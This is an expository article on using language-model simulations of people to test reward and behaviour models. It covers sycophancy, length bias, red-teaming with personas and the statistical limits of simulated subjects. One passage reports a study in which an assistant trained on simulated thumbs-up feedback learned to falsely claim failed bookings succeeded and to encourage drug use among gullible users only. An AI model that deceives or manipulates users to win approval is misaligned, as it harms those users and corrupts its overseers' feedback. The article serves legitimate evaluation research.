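# Language-model simulations of people as test subjects for preference and behaviour models, and the limits of their validity

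## Preference models, behaviour models and simulated test subjects

A preference model predicts which of several outputs people would prefer. A behaviour model predicts what people will choose or do. Developers use preference models mainly to train chat assistants, and behaviour models to order social feeds, recommend products and forecast choices. Both are hard to test because the right answers have to come from people, and asking people is slow and expensive. Many developers therefore use a language model to simulate people. It receives a description of someone, then writes, reacts or chooses in that person's place. The value of such a test depends on how the model under test works and on what the simulated person has to supply.

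### How a preference model works and fails

Training starts from comparisons. A person reads a request and two answers, and picks the better answer. From many thousands of such picks a developer trains a model to give any answer a single number, its score, so that the gaps between scores account for the picks. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model. For a request x and two answers y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂):

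P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

The chance that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, a one-point difference gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73 per cent chance, and a three-point difference gives it about a 95 per cent chance.

A reward model is a preference model that a developer uses to train another model. The assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards the kind of answer that scored well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A simpler use, best-of-N, draws N answers and shows the user only the top-scoring one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how favouring high-scoring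 answers affects an unwanted trait. Under light training pressure, the trait spreads if answers that have it score higher on average than those that lack it. Under heavy pressure, the highest scores matter most, so a few bad answers with extremely high scores can make the trait spread even if answers that have it score lower on average.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which at the time led RewardBench2, a public ranking of reward models. They took questions on which each model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. With that line added, the Skywork model favoured the user's wrong answer in 31 per cent of cases. The rates for the five models ranged from 24 to 63 per cent.

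Researchers call this failure sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, use the term only for inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction or resistance. By that standard, human raters seem less responsible for sycophancy than is usually claimed. In three large sets of human choices, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result in all three. The tilt towards agreement was often largest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on many correct claims may still learn a broader link between agreement and reward.

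The fault also affects only some questions. Shapira and colleagues scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user held a false belief. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made flattery more common on those questions and less common on the rest. A tester therefore has to find out which kinds of question are affected.

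Length is another long-suspected source of bias in reward models, and the direction of the bias has changed. Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct solutions to school maths problems from about 171 words to 477. The oldest of the five reward models they tested scored the padded solutions higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to counter that bias, tended to score short wrong answers above long right ones, which a test that checks only for a preference for padding would miss.

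Preference models can also serve people poorly when their wishes differ from the majority's. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, gives a hypothetical example in which 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful caveats. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent that split accurately as a gap of about 0.4 points. But an assistant that always shows the top-scoring answer will always be direct, so 40 per cent of its users will get the style they like less. Elle compared the scores that seven open reward models gave to survey answers with the opinions of 60 American demographic groups. The order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was broadly the same across the models, and Southerners with less formal education were the closest match. Earlier work cited in the position paper had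 found that language models leaned towards liberal, educated, Western opinion.

### Behaviour models

X, for example, uses a behaviour model to rank posts in its For You feed. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the version X published in 2023 takes in several thousand facts about the reader, the author and the post, and predicts how likely the reader is to reply, repost, like, click through to the author's profile, watch the video or react badly. The system multiplies each probability by a weight (13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like), adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

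Suppose post A has a 2 per cent chance of a reply and a 10 per cent chance of a like, while post B has chances of 0.5 per cent and 30 per cent. A's weighted total is 0.32 and B's is about 0.22, so A ranks first. In August 2026 X published new weights, which lowered the weight for a reply to 5. If the weight for a like were unchanged, A would score 0.15 and B 0.175, so B would rank first even though the predictions about the reader were the same. A bad feed can therefore come from wrong predictions or from giving too much weight to the wrong reactions, and a tester needs to know which.

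Other behaviour models are language models trained further on records of what people did. Centaur was trained on data from psychology experiments, and *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists successors that draw on large social surveys or social media. These models typically fail by predicting the wrong behaviour, such as forecasting that a participant will take a gamble that she then declines.

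A recommender or assistant that learns from its users' reactions can also fail by influencing those users. If training rewards a like or a thumbs-up, the model gets the same reward for changing people until they react favourably as for giving them what they already wanted. From here on, "target model" means the model under test, which may be the preference model, the behaviour model, or an assistant tuned on one of them.

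### Red-teaming with invented people

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs or situations that make a model fail. The name comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy, and the practice spread to cybersecurity and then to AI development. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners and concluded that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook context and the particular user. This is a serious omission for preference models. The message that exposes a reward model's preference for flattery will usually come from someone who is sincerely mistaken and isn't trying to break anything, so testers need many kinds of ordinary people.

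A simulated subject is a language model made to answer or act as such a person, and the language model behind it is the simulator. One simulator can play thousands of people, given a different persona prompt for each. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, start theirs with "You are an ordinary person chatting with an AI assistant". They add two or three sentences on a trait such as extraversion, and five dull facts about the person's life. Some prompts are much barer. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives as one of its descriptions "Be Impatient: Expect fast, to-the-point answers". An invented prompt for a test of flattery might read:

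> You are Marta, 58, a school caretaker in Leeds. You left school at sixteen and dislike being talked down to. You believe that antibiotics cure colds, because a course of them once seemed to work for you. You have a cold now and some tablets left over from last year. Write to the assistant as you would to a neighbour who knows about medicine.

A silicon sample is a set of simulated survey respondents that mirrors a human population, for example by matching the electorate's mix of ages, regions and party loyalties. A digital twin copies one real person, using that person's own answers, interviews or conversations. In *PRISM-X*, for instance, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants. Marta is neither, because nobody chose her to represent caretakers and there is no real Marta to check her against.

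### Four roles

The least demanding use of a simulated person is to write test inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 3,298 messages to suit 953 synthetic personas, with the aim of drawing out undue agreement. The target model answers each message once, and the persona has no further part. A separate grader, using notes on whether each claim is true, decides whether the agreement was proper. Each message was supposed to use a particular tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, but many did not clearly do so. When two other language models checked a sample of 210 messages, both found the assigned tactic in only 76 per cent, and agreed that it was the main one in 23 per cent. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also uses personas to help build attacks that test an assistant and its reward model together, since either can fail alone or both can fail at once.

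A simulated conversation partner has to keep the conversation going and respond to what the target model says. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) had 30 simulated users, who combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six conversational aims, talk with nine chatbots. It describes them as stress tests, not faithful copies of real patients. In tests of a recommender, the simulated user responds to a stream of posts instead. The prompt in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) tells the simulated reader to follow the author, like the post, read the replies or ignore it, and requires one of the first three at least once every five posts. Some of the resulting engagement therefore comes from this requirement, regardless of the persona. Results can also depend on which language model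 plays the user. When Yan and colleagues changed that model in their study of when users treat an assistant as having a mind, both the overall level of this tendency and the traits that raised it changed.

A simulated subject may also play the person being influenced, while the tester watches for changes in what that person does or approves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, where the booking tool always failed, the assistant learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through. In another, it learned to encourage harmful habits such as drug use. When only 2 per cent of the users were gullible, it did this with them and behaved properly with the rest. The prompt made these users gullible, so the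 experiment shows what training would do if such users existed. Williams and colleagues think it plausible that a small minority of real users react this way, but their simulation does not measure how many.

The reference role is the most demanding because the tester uses the simulated subject's judgement as the standard for marking the target model right or wrong. If Marta's simulator picks the blunt answer about antibiotics and the reward model scores the soothing one higher, the tester records an error by the reward model. A wrong verdict from Marta therefore puts a false entry in the results, which is worse than the single test wasted by a clumsy message. Testers are most tempted to use her this way when no answer key exists. Fein and colleagues say that most of their tests cover only questions with checkable answers, and that much of what people ask an assistant has no such answer.

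### Why developers simulate, and since when

The most obvious reason to use simulated users is that they cost less than human evaluators. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which tested simulated users on maths tutoring and document writing, puts the cost of its best method at under 3 per cent of the cost of human evaluation. Its simulated results had a rank correlation of 0.77 with human judgements, up from 0.61 for a simpler prompt. That is good enough for rough comparisons, but many individual results could still be wrong. Speed also matters, because a developer who changes a reward model may want to test it again the next day.

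Simulation also allows experiments that would be impossible with people. Yan and colleagues point out that nobody can randomly assign attachment anxiety to real users, so they assigned it to simulated users by prompt, along with twelve other characteristics, across 23,400 conversations. Other experiments would be wrong to run on people, such as testing a chatbot that may encourage drug use on patients. *DIAL* (2025) built its simulator from consenting users' conversations with a mental health chatbot. One purpose was to let developers try out changes without exposing users to the poor versions. The paper adds that others could use the same simulators to train systems for engagement at the expense of users' well-being.

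Simulated users are older than language models. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) traces them to statistical models of telephone-style dialogue in 1997, and then to hand-written rules that gave the simulated user a goal and a list of things still to do. Large language models removed the need for rules. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to answer American election surveys as if it were real respondents, and in 2023 AlpacaFarm used language models in place of the paid annotators who compare answers. Most simulated users since then have been ordinary assistants instructed to act like a customer. Some researchers now train models specifically to simulate users, and *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that its trained models behave more like real users than role-playing assistants do. Yan and colleagues use one such model, OSim-8B, to simulate users in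 their tests, and *BehaviorBench* (2026) evaluates the same model as a behaviour model.

### A reward model and 1,000 simulated people

Suppose a developer suspects that a reward model overvalues agreement with the user. She writes 1,000 persona prompts like Marta's. Of these, 600 contain a false belief, 250 a true one, and 150 a matter of judgement, such as whether someone was right to stay away from a brother's wedding. The simulator turns each prompt into a message. For each message, she prepares two answers of equal length, one that agrees and one that disagrees, and the reward model scores both.

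The true beliefs are a control, since a reward model that always favoured contradiction would score very well on the false ones. One reward model that Fein and colleagues tested followed the user's suggestion 99.6 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 58 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and either figure would be misleading without the other.

Suppose the reward model scores the agreeing answer higher for 210 of the 600 false beliefs. The developer can call those errors without consulting Marta or anyone else, because antibiotics do not cure colds. Suppose the model also scores agreement higher in 100 of the 150 matters of judgement. To call that too many, she needs to know how often people would want agreement. She uses the simulated people as the reference, and they choose agreement 60 times. Her claim that the reward model overvalues agreement then depends on the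 simulated figure. Real people might have chosen agreement 100 times, in which case the reward model matches their preferences and any objection is to those preferences.

The number is also hard to settle with human data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied moral and interpersonal claims that their grader had marked as invalid. The preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of answers, leaned towards agreement by 23.4 percentage points. The preferences of annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries that aims to capture diverse values, leaned away from agreement by 2.3 points. The developer therefore has to specify which real people her 1,000 simulated people should resemble before she asks whether they do.

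## What a test on simulated people can establish

A developer who has run a reward model on 1,000 simulated people may want to conclude that the model has a failure, that it fails more than another model, that the failure affects a certain share of users, or that no serious failure remains. Each conclusion requires the simulated people to meet different conditions.

| Claim | Example | What has to be true |
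|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | The reward model scored a false answer above a correct one | Something other than the simulator shows that the output is wrong, and a real person could plausibly write the message |
| One model fails more than another | The new reward model favours flattery less than the old one | Both models face the same people, the simulator's errors favour neither model, and the mix of cases resembles real use |
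| A failure affects a given share of people | The reward model favours agreement for 35 per cent of users with a false belief | The simulated people match real users in everything that affects the failure, including how common each kind of user is |
| No serious failure remains | The assistant is ready for release | The simulated people produce every kind of message and reaction that could set off a serious failure, and the tester notices when one occurs |

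### One checked case proves a failure

The developer needs only one case to show that a failure exists. Suppose the reward model gives a higher score to an answer that tells Marta to take her leftover antibiotics for a cold than to one that explains why they won't help. Anyone can run the same text through the same model and get the same scores, whether a language model, a real caretaker in Leeds or the developer wrote Marta's message. An assistant's answers vary from run to run, so the developer would repeat the request several times. Some failures can be checked against a log. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, the booking tool's failure was enough to prove the assistant wrong.

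The simulated person does affect whether the failure matters. If a reward model gives absurd scores to a message that no one would ever send, fixing that would help nobody. But the developer can often judge whether someone would send the message by reading it or by finding a similar one in her logs, without knowing how common such messages are.

Things are different in the reference role, where the simulator's mistakes count against the target. Take the 150 matters of judgement, and suppose that the simulator picks the answer real people would reject in 20 per cent of them. The reward model does so in 10 per cent, and the two sets of mistakes are unrelated. With only two answers to choose from, the simulator and the reward model disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

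0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

Suppose a developer tests a reward model against a simulator on 150 choices between two options. The simulator is wrong about what real people prefer in 30 cases and the reward model in 15, including three cases where both are wrong. In those three cases they agree, so the test records no error. They disagree in the 39 cases where only one is wrong (27 for the simulator and 12 for the reward model), so the developer would report an error rate of 26 per cent for a model whose true rate is 10 per cent. A reward model that never made a mistake would still appear to fail 20 per cent of the time, and a model could get a perfect result only by copying the simulator's mistakes.

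### A stable result can still be wrong

The reward model scored agreement higher for 210 of the 600 false beliefs, or 35 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points by the usual formula. That margin covers only chance variation among the people this simulator might have produced from similar prompts. Simulating 60,000 people would shrink the margin to 0.4 points, but the estimate could be just as far from the rate among real users.

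A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid if it measures what the tester wants to measure. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research centre's blog, describes how Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr studied reliability and validity separately. They repeated a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, collected three samples of real people, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

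The method of generating respondents had a large effect on reliability. When a single prompt produced a whole batch, the average pass rate for consistency between waves was 0.59. Generating respondents one after another raised it to 0.75. Creating a varied set of personas first, then expanding it into a larger sample, raised it to 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for real people. Yet average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions.

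The survey covered one type of product, and the human answers came from paid participants recruited through Prolific, so the exact figures may not carry over to preferences between chatbot answers. Still, the better methods improved consistency much more than agreement with people. A developer who repeats her test next week and finds 208 errors instead of 210 has learned that her simulator is consistent, but not whether it responds as real users would.

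### Right answers in the wrong combinations

A simulator can also predict answers to individual questions well and still produce combinations of answers that no real person would give. Suppose half of real users like blunt answers, and the same half welcome correction. A simulator that gets both proportions right but treats the two traits as unrelated will produce a quarter of its users liking bluntness and resenting correction, though no real users do. A developer who checks each question separately will not find this error. If she then tests how the reward model treats users who like bluntness but resent correction, none of her results will be about real users.

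Predictive accuracy measures how closely individual predictions match what people said. It doesn't establish what psychologists call construct validity. A construct is something they can't observe directly, such as engagement with one's work, and have to infer from several answers. A questionnaire has construct validity if those answers relate to each other, and to other measures, in the way the construct requires.

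Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, checked for construct validity with a 68-question survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about attitudes to change at work, engagement and performance. They gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 real respondents, had the models answer the survey, and combined six kinds of similarity to the human data into one score. The models generally got the direction of relationships right. But the best model scored 0.81, while a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces the spread of each answer and the correlations between answers without a language model, scored 0.82. The 100 people's real answers scored 0.89.

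The comparison is slightly unfair to the language models, because the copula needed human answers from other employees, which a developer with no human data would not have. Other results reflect worse on the language models. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a statistical model on the synthetic answers and used it to predict the answers of real people it had not seen, it did worse than guessing the average (an R² of −0.14, against 0.28 for the human comparison).

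Seven indirect effects did not show up in the human data. In an indirect effect, one thing is thought to influence another through a third, as when attitudes to change affect performance through engagement. The synthetic data produced statistically significant results for four of the seven. The human survey had only 263 people, so some of those effects may be real but too small for it to detect. Even so, a researcher with only the synthetic answers would have reported four findings that the human survey did not support.

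### The conditions for replacing people

Developers usually defend a simulator by showing that it matched people in another setting, for example that it reproduced the direction of a known effect or that human judges could not tell its answers from real ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this heuristic validation and argues that it can justify exploratory work but not treating simulated answers as interchangeable with human ones. People who do well on one task usually do well on similar ones, but that isn't a safe assumption with language models. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) cites a model that correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote poems that broke it.

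According to Ludwig and colleagues, a language model's output can safely replace real data if none of the test data leaked into the model's training and the model's errors leave the estimated quantity unchanged. Hullman and colleagues apply these two conditions to simulated people.

Training leakage means that the simulator's training data included the cases on which the developer tests it, so its score partly measures memorization. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they instructed it to ignore anything later than the bill's date, it still completed 330.

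The word-for-word completions are much better evidence of leakage than GPT-4o's predictions of whether bills would pass the House. Those predictions were correct 91.2 per cent of the time, which Ludwig and colleagues consider impressive and attribute to leakage. But only 7.4 per cent of the bills passed, so predicting failure every time would have been correct 92.6 per cent of the time.

A developer who checks her simulator against a public collection of human preferences runs the same risk, since the simulator may have trained on it. She can use a model whose weights came out before anyone collected the preferences, or human answers that have never been public. If she cares only about a fixed set of questions, she can also test the simulator on a random sample of them. Suppose it has memorised half of a set of 10,000. A random 200 will contain about 100 memorised questions, so its accuracy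 on the 200 is a fair estimate of its accuracy on all 10,000, but not of its accuracy on questions that users will ask next year. Hullman and colleagues report that in a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects, only one had used new scenarios.

The condition on errors is harder to meet. Suppose the developer wants to know whether people who left school at sixteen want agreement more than other people do. Let Z be 1 for early leavers and 0 for everyone else. Let Y be 1 if a real person would choose the agreeing answer and 0 if not, and let Ŷ be the simulator's prediction, which equals Y plus an error ε. The gap between the two groups is the covariance of Z and Y, which measures how far they rise and fall together, divided by the variance of Z. If she uses the simulated answers instead, she gets:

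Cov(Z, Ŷ) / Var(Z) = Cov(Z, Y + ε) / Var(Z) = Cov(Z, Y) / Var(Z) + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

The first term on the right is the true gap and the second is the bias. The bias is zero only if the error is unrelated to the group.

Suppose that early leavers make up half the sample and that 40 per cent of real people in both groups would choose agreement. In the simulation, the figures are 45 per cent for early leavers and 35 per cent for everyone else. The overall average is correct, and each group's figure is off by only 5 points. But Cov(Z, ε) is 0.025 and Var(Z) is 0.25, so the bias is 0.10, and the developer reports a gap of 10 percentage points that does not exist. If the simulator had overstated both groups' figures by 10 points, the developer would have correctly found no gap, even though the average would have been wrong. Whether an error matters therefore depends on what the developer is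 estimating.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) show in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* that labels that look accurate can badly distort a later analysis. They used artificial data in which a labeller sorted documents into two classes and got 90 per cent of them right. They then used the labels in a regression, as a researcher might to find out which kinds of people post hate speech. The estimates were substantially biased, by roughly 30 per cent according to Hullman and colleagues' description of the simulation, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. The example concerns documents, not simulated people. The damage also depends on where the errors fall, which can't be worked out from an accuracy figure, so labels that are 90 per cent accurate won't always do this much harm.

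These standards may be stricter than the developer needs, because she has only one question and may be able to accept some error. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a language model is safe for every possible question only if it reproduces the human measurement everywhere, which no simulator will do. Their mathematics also shows that if the errors are all small, the bias is limited. If the simulator is never more than 5 points out for either group, a simulated gap of 30 points means a real gap of at least 20. However, she needs human answers from both groups to know that the error is at most 5 points, and she can also use those answers to correct the estimate.

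Without human data, a developer can still get some warning that a result is unreliable by changing the simulator or rewording the prompt. Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news, with nine prompts each, and then estimated how the labels related to share returns. The size of the relationship, and sometimes its direction, changed with the model and prompt. If a developer's result changes in this way, she has reason to distrust it. If it stays the same, it may still be wrong, because the different versions may share an error. She could also, without meaning to, keep rewording the prompt until she got the result she expected.

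### Comparing two models

Comparisons look safer because some errors cancel out. If the simulator makes Marta too easy to please, it will inflate her ratings of both assistants, and the difference between the ratings may still be right. Hullman and colleagues summarise a formal version of this argument by Petyr Perkowski, who splits the simulator's error into one part that belongs to the person and another that depends on which assistant she is rating. Subtracting one rating from the other removes the personal part. This leaves the real difference plus any difference between the errors for the two assistants, so the comparison is right on average only if those errors are equal on average.

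*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that a simulated person will often change with the assistant being tested. A persona prompt leaves out most facts about a person, and the simulator infers them from the rest of the conversation, including the assistant's replies. In the paper's example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to two health coaches. The simulator makes him a serious athlete when the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and someone less active when the coach speaks more generally. If he rates the second coach higher, that coach may be better, or the less active version of him may be easier to please.

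In a real experiment, the man's history is fixed before he meets either coach, but what a coach says to a simulated man can change his history. Lin and colleagues call this user drift and compare it to the problem with observational studies, where people who choose different treatments may have differed from the start.

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about things that the assistant could not have changed, such as their race. For example, users might be asked whether they played competitive sport at school. If 60 per cent of those who met the technical coach say yes, against 40 per cent of those who met the other, the total variation distance is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. This is half the sum of the absolute differences across the possible answers. Without drift it would be close to zero, apart from chance. Lin and colleagues found signs of drift in several major families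 of models, both open and proprietary.

The check works only with well-chosen questions. A question about race may miss a change in the simulated person's fitness, and a question about beliefs is risky because a conversation can change a real person's beliefs too. One proposed remedy is to write the facts that drift into the persona prompt so that they are the same for both assistants. This reduced the bias when the added facts were relevant to the experiment. Adding less relevant facts helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse.

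The developer with two reward models can avoid drift altogether. She has the simulator write its 1,000 messages once, prepares the pairs of answers, and has both reward models score the same pairs. She can then tell which model made fewer errors on the simulated messages that involve false beliefs, where she knows the right answer.

To tell which model is better for her users, she also needs the simulated messages to cover topics in the same proportions as the real ones. Suppose model A makes errors on 10 per cent of medical beliefs and 40 per cent of political ones, while model B makes errors on 25 and 20 per cent. If 80 per cent of the simulated messages are medical and the rest political, A looks better, with an error rate of 16 per cent against B's 24 per cent. But if only 30 per cent of the real messages are medical, A's rate is 31 per cent and B's is 21.5 per cent. She would have chosen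 the worse model for her users even though the error rates for each topic were correct.

### When the test finds nothing

Suppose a developer draws 300 people at random from her future users, lets each of them use the assistant, and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate per person is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that would still give such a clean result 5 per cent of the time, she solves:

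(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This assumes that her sample was random and that she would have noticed a failure. Even so, a rate of 1 per cent among a million users would mean 10,000 people harmed. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, she would need to test about 30,000 people without a failure.

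Zero failures among 300 simulated people gives no such limit for real users. At best it limits the failure rate among the people that this simulator would produce from these prompts. Suppose that 90 per cent of what real users write and do is also the kind of thing the simulated people write and do, in the right proportions. For that 90 per cent, the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. For the other 10 per cent, the test contains no information, and every one of those cases could be a failure. The overall rate could then be as high as:

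0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

That limit is nearly 11 per cent. If the developer ran the test on 30,000 simulated people and still found no failure, it would fall only to about 10 per cent. In practice she wouldn't know that the overlap was 90 per cent, because she would need real users to measure it.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which the assistant learned to manipulate gullible users, shows why the missing part can matter so much. If 2 per cent of real users were that gullible, as in the simulation, a random sample of 300 would contain six of them on average and would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of containing none. A simulated sample might contain none if the developer hadn't thought to ask for any. NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, a set of guidelines for market researchers, argues more generally that when researchers add variety to a simulated sample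 through prompts, they choose that variety themselves and miss the unforeseen effects a human sample would bring.

### Does exploratory use need less proof?

Many people who use simulated subjects would accept these limits but say that they use simulation only to decide what to test on people, and that the human test will catch the mistakes. Hullman and colleagues call this approach simulate-then-validate and agree that it carries less risk than replacing human subjects. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also point out that the requirements depend on the use. A pilot study may need only to get the direction of an effect right, while full replacement requires the simulation to match every property of the human data.

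Some of their own results support the reply. Switching a simulated employee's role between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 of a human standard deviation, close to the 0.46 difference between real managers and other staff. For education, the shift was 0.33, compared with 0.44 among real people. A developer checking whether job or schooling affects a model's behaviour could get useful leads from simulations of that quality.

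The reply works best when the developer is looking for failures that she can check against known facts. She can rule out a bad lead about antibiotics in a few minutes. The reply is weaker when every lead needs a human study, because the simulator may produce too many leads. Hullman and colleagues note that many effects in social science are small, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.35, and that most of the effects a researcher might look for don't exist. Under those conditions, even a slight bias in the simulator can produce many false leads.

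Suppose a developer has 200 suspicions about how her reward model misjudges what people want, of which 10 are correct. The simulator flags 8 of those 10, along with 38 (20 per cent) of the other 190. That gives her 46 leads, of which about one in six is real. The simulator is still useful, because she can find 8 of the 10 failures with 46 human studies instead of 200. If she can run only a few studies, she will want to start with the leads that have the largest simulated effects. But Hullman and colleagues warn that simulated rankings are less precise than they look. In one set of experiments they cite, simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both mistakes were among the smaller effects.

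The human studies can rule out the 38 false leads, but they can't recover the two real failures that the simulator missed, because the developer never tests those two on anyone. This is the main weakness in the claim that exploration needs less proof, which holds only for the leads she follows up. She can reduce the problem by also testing a random sample of the 154 suspicions that the simulator did not flag. If she tested 30 of them, she would have about a 35 per cent chance of including at least one of the two missed failures.

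## Matching averages and missing variety

Researchers have compared simulated people with real ones mostly in surveys and survey experiments, because the human answers already exist. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues, whose GPT-3 respondents were among the first silicon samples, proposed a standard for such comparisons called algorithmic fidelity. It is how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output match those in a particular human population. By this definition, a simulator of churchgoing farmers has to reproduce the share who favour gun control, what else those supporters believe, and how much the farmers disagree with one another. Most later tests checked something easier, usually an average or the difference between two averages.

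### Success with averages

Some of those tests went very well. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a typical experiment, one group reads a message, another does not, and the effect is the difference between their average answers. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as members of both groups and calculated the same difference. An earlier version with slightly different counts, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects, which equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation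 can't explain the whole result.

A correlation of 0.85 means that GPT-4 was good at distinguishing large effects from small ones. It doesn't mean that the predicted effects were the right size, because doubling every prediction would not change the correlation. It also doesn't measure how much individuals differed, since each effect is a difference between two averages.

Cui and colleagues ran a broader test, with less favourable results, by replacing the participants in 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The simulations reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, meaning the effects of changing one factor on its own. But where the human study had found no effect, they produced a statistically significant one up to 83 per cent of the time. If a single simulator had both rates, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence that the effect exists.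 Some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, but this is unlikely to explain most of the 83 per cent.

The market-research figure that enthusiasts quote most comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), in which researchers from Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs simulated 57 surveys about personal care products. Their best method reached 90 per cent of human test–retest reliability. To calculate this, they correlated the simulated and human averages for purchase intent across products, then divided the result by the correlation between two groups of real people. If two human groups would correlate at 0.8, for example, a score of 90 per cent means that the simulated group correlated with people at 0.72. The score is not the percentage of buyers predicted correctly. A company could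 use these results to help choose which products to develop, but not to conclude that any particular simulated shopper resembled a real one.

### Pew's test on opinion surveys

Simulated averages were much less accurate on ordinary opinion questions. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports a test by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The simulated results differed from the human ones by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. The error was above 15 points on about 28 per cent of the questions, and it averaged about 16 points for Republicans and 15 for Black adults.

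The reason can't be that the prompts described respondents in too little detail. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the researchers built digital twins of thousands of panel members who had answered both the original survey and an earlier one on political attitudes. Each prompt gave the person's age, education, race, income, county, religious attendance and recent votes, among other facts. It also included 71 variables from the earlier survey, on topics ranging from trust in other people to cuts in Social Security, and observations about the person that GPT-5.1 had written in the role of a social scientist.

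The twins then took three surveys from January (6,700 twins), March (3,398) and April 2026 (4,981). They answered one question at a time, in the same language and order as the people they copied, with their earlier answers still in the prompt. Pew chose this method to see where the simulation went wrong for individuals and groups. It notes that asking a model directly for a population's overall figures generally gives more accurate averages, so 12 points may not be the best that simulation can do. But a developer testing a preference model usually needs simulated individuals, who can write messages to an assistant and react to its replies.

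Some of the errors arose because the model was out of date. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), 37 per cent of American adults approved of President Trump's performance in January and 34 per cent in April. The simulated figure was 46 per cent both times, close to the level Pew had measured among real people in early 2025. The twins matched Democrats well, but 88 per cent of Republican twins approved in April, against 69 per cent of real Republicans. A developer who simulates users' opinions of her product could miss a change in the same way.

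The twins' answers also varied far too little. Pew Research Center found that 98 per cent of twins answered that China gained more than the United States from their trade, compared with 42 per cent of real adults. Every twin answered that China's influence was growing, compared with 62 per cent of people. On 47 per cent of the questions, no twin chose at least one of the available answers, which never happened with the human panel. Answers about daily life also varied too little. No twin gave an answer of four hours' sleep or less, or ten hours or more, while 7 per cent of people did. Only 1 per cent of twins answered that they had visited ten or more countries, compared with 13 per cent of people. When an opinion question offered "not sure", twins chose it 4 per cent of the time and people 16 per cent.

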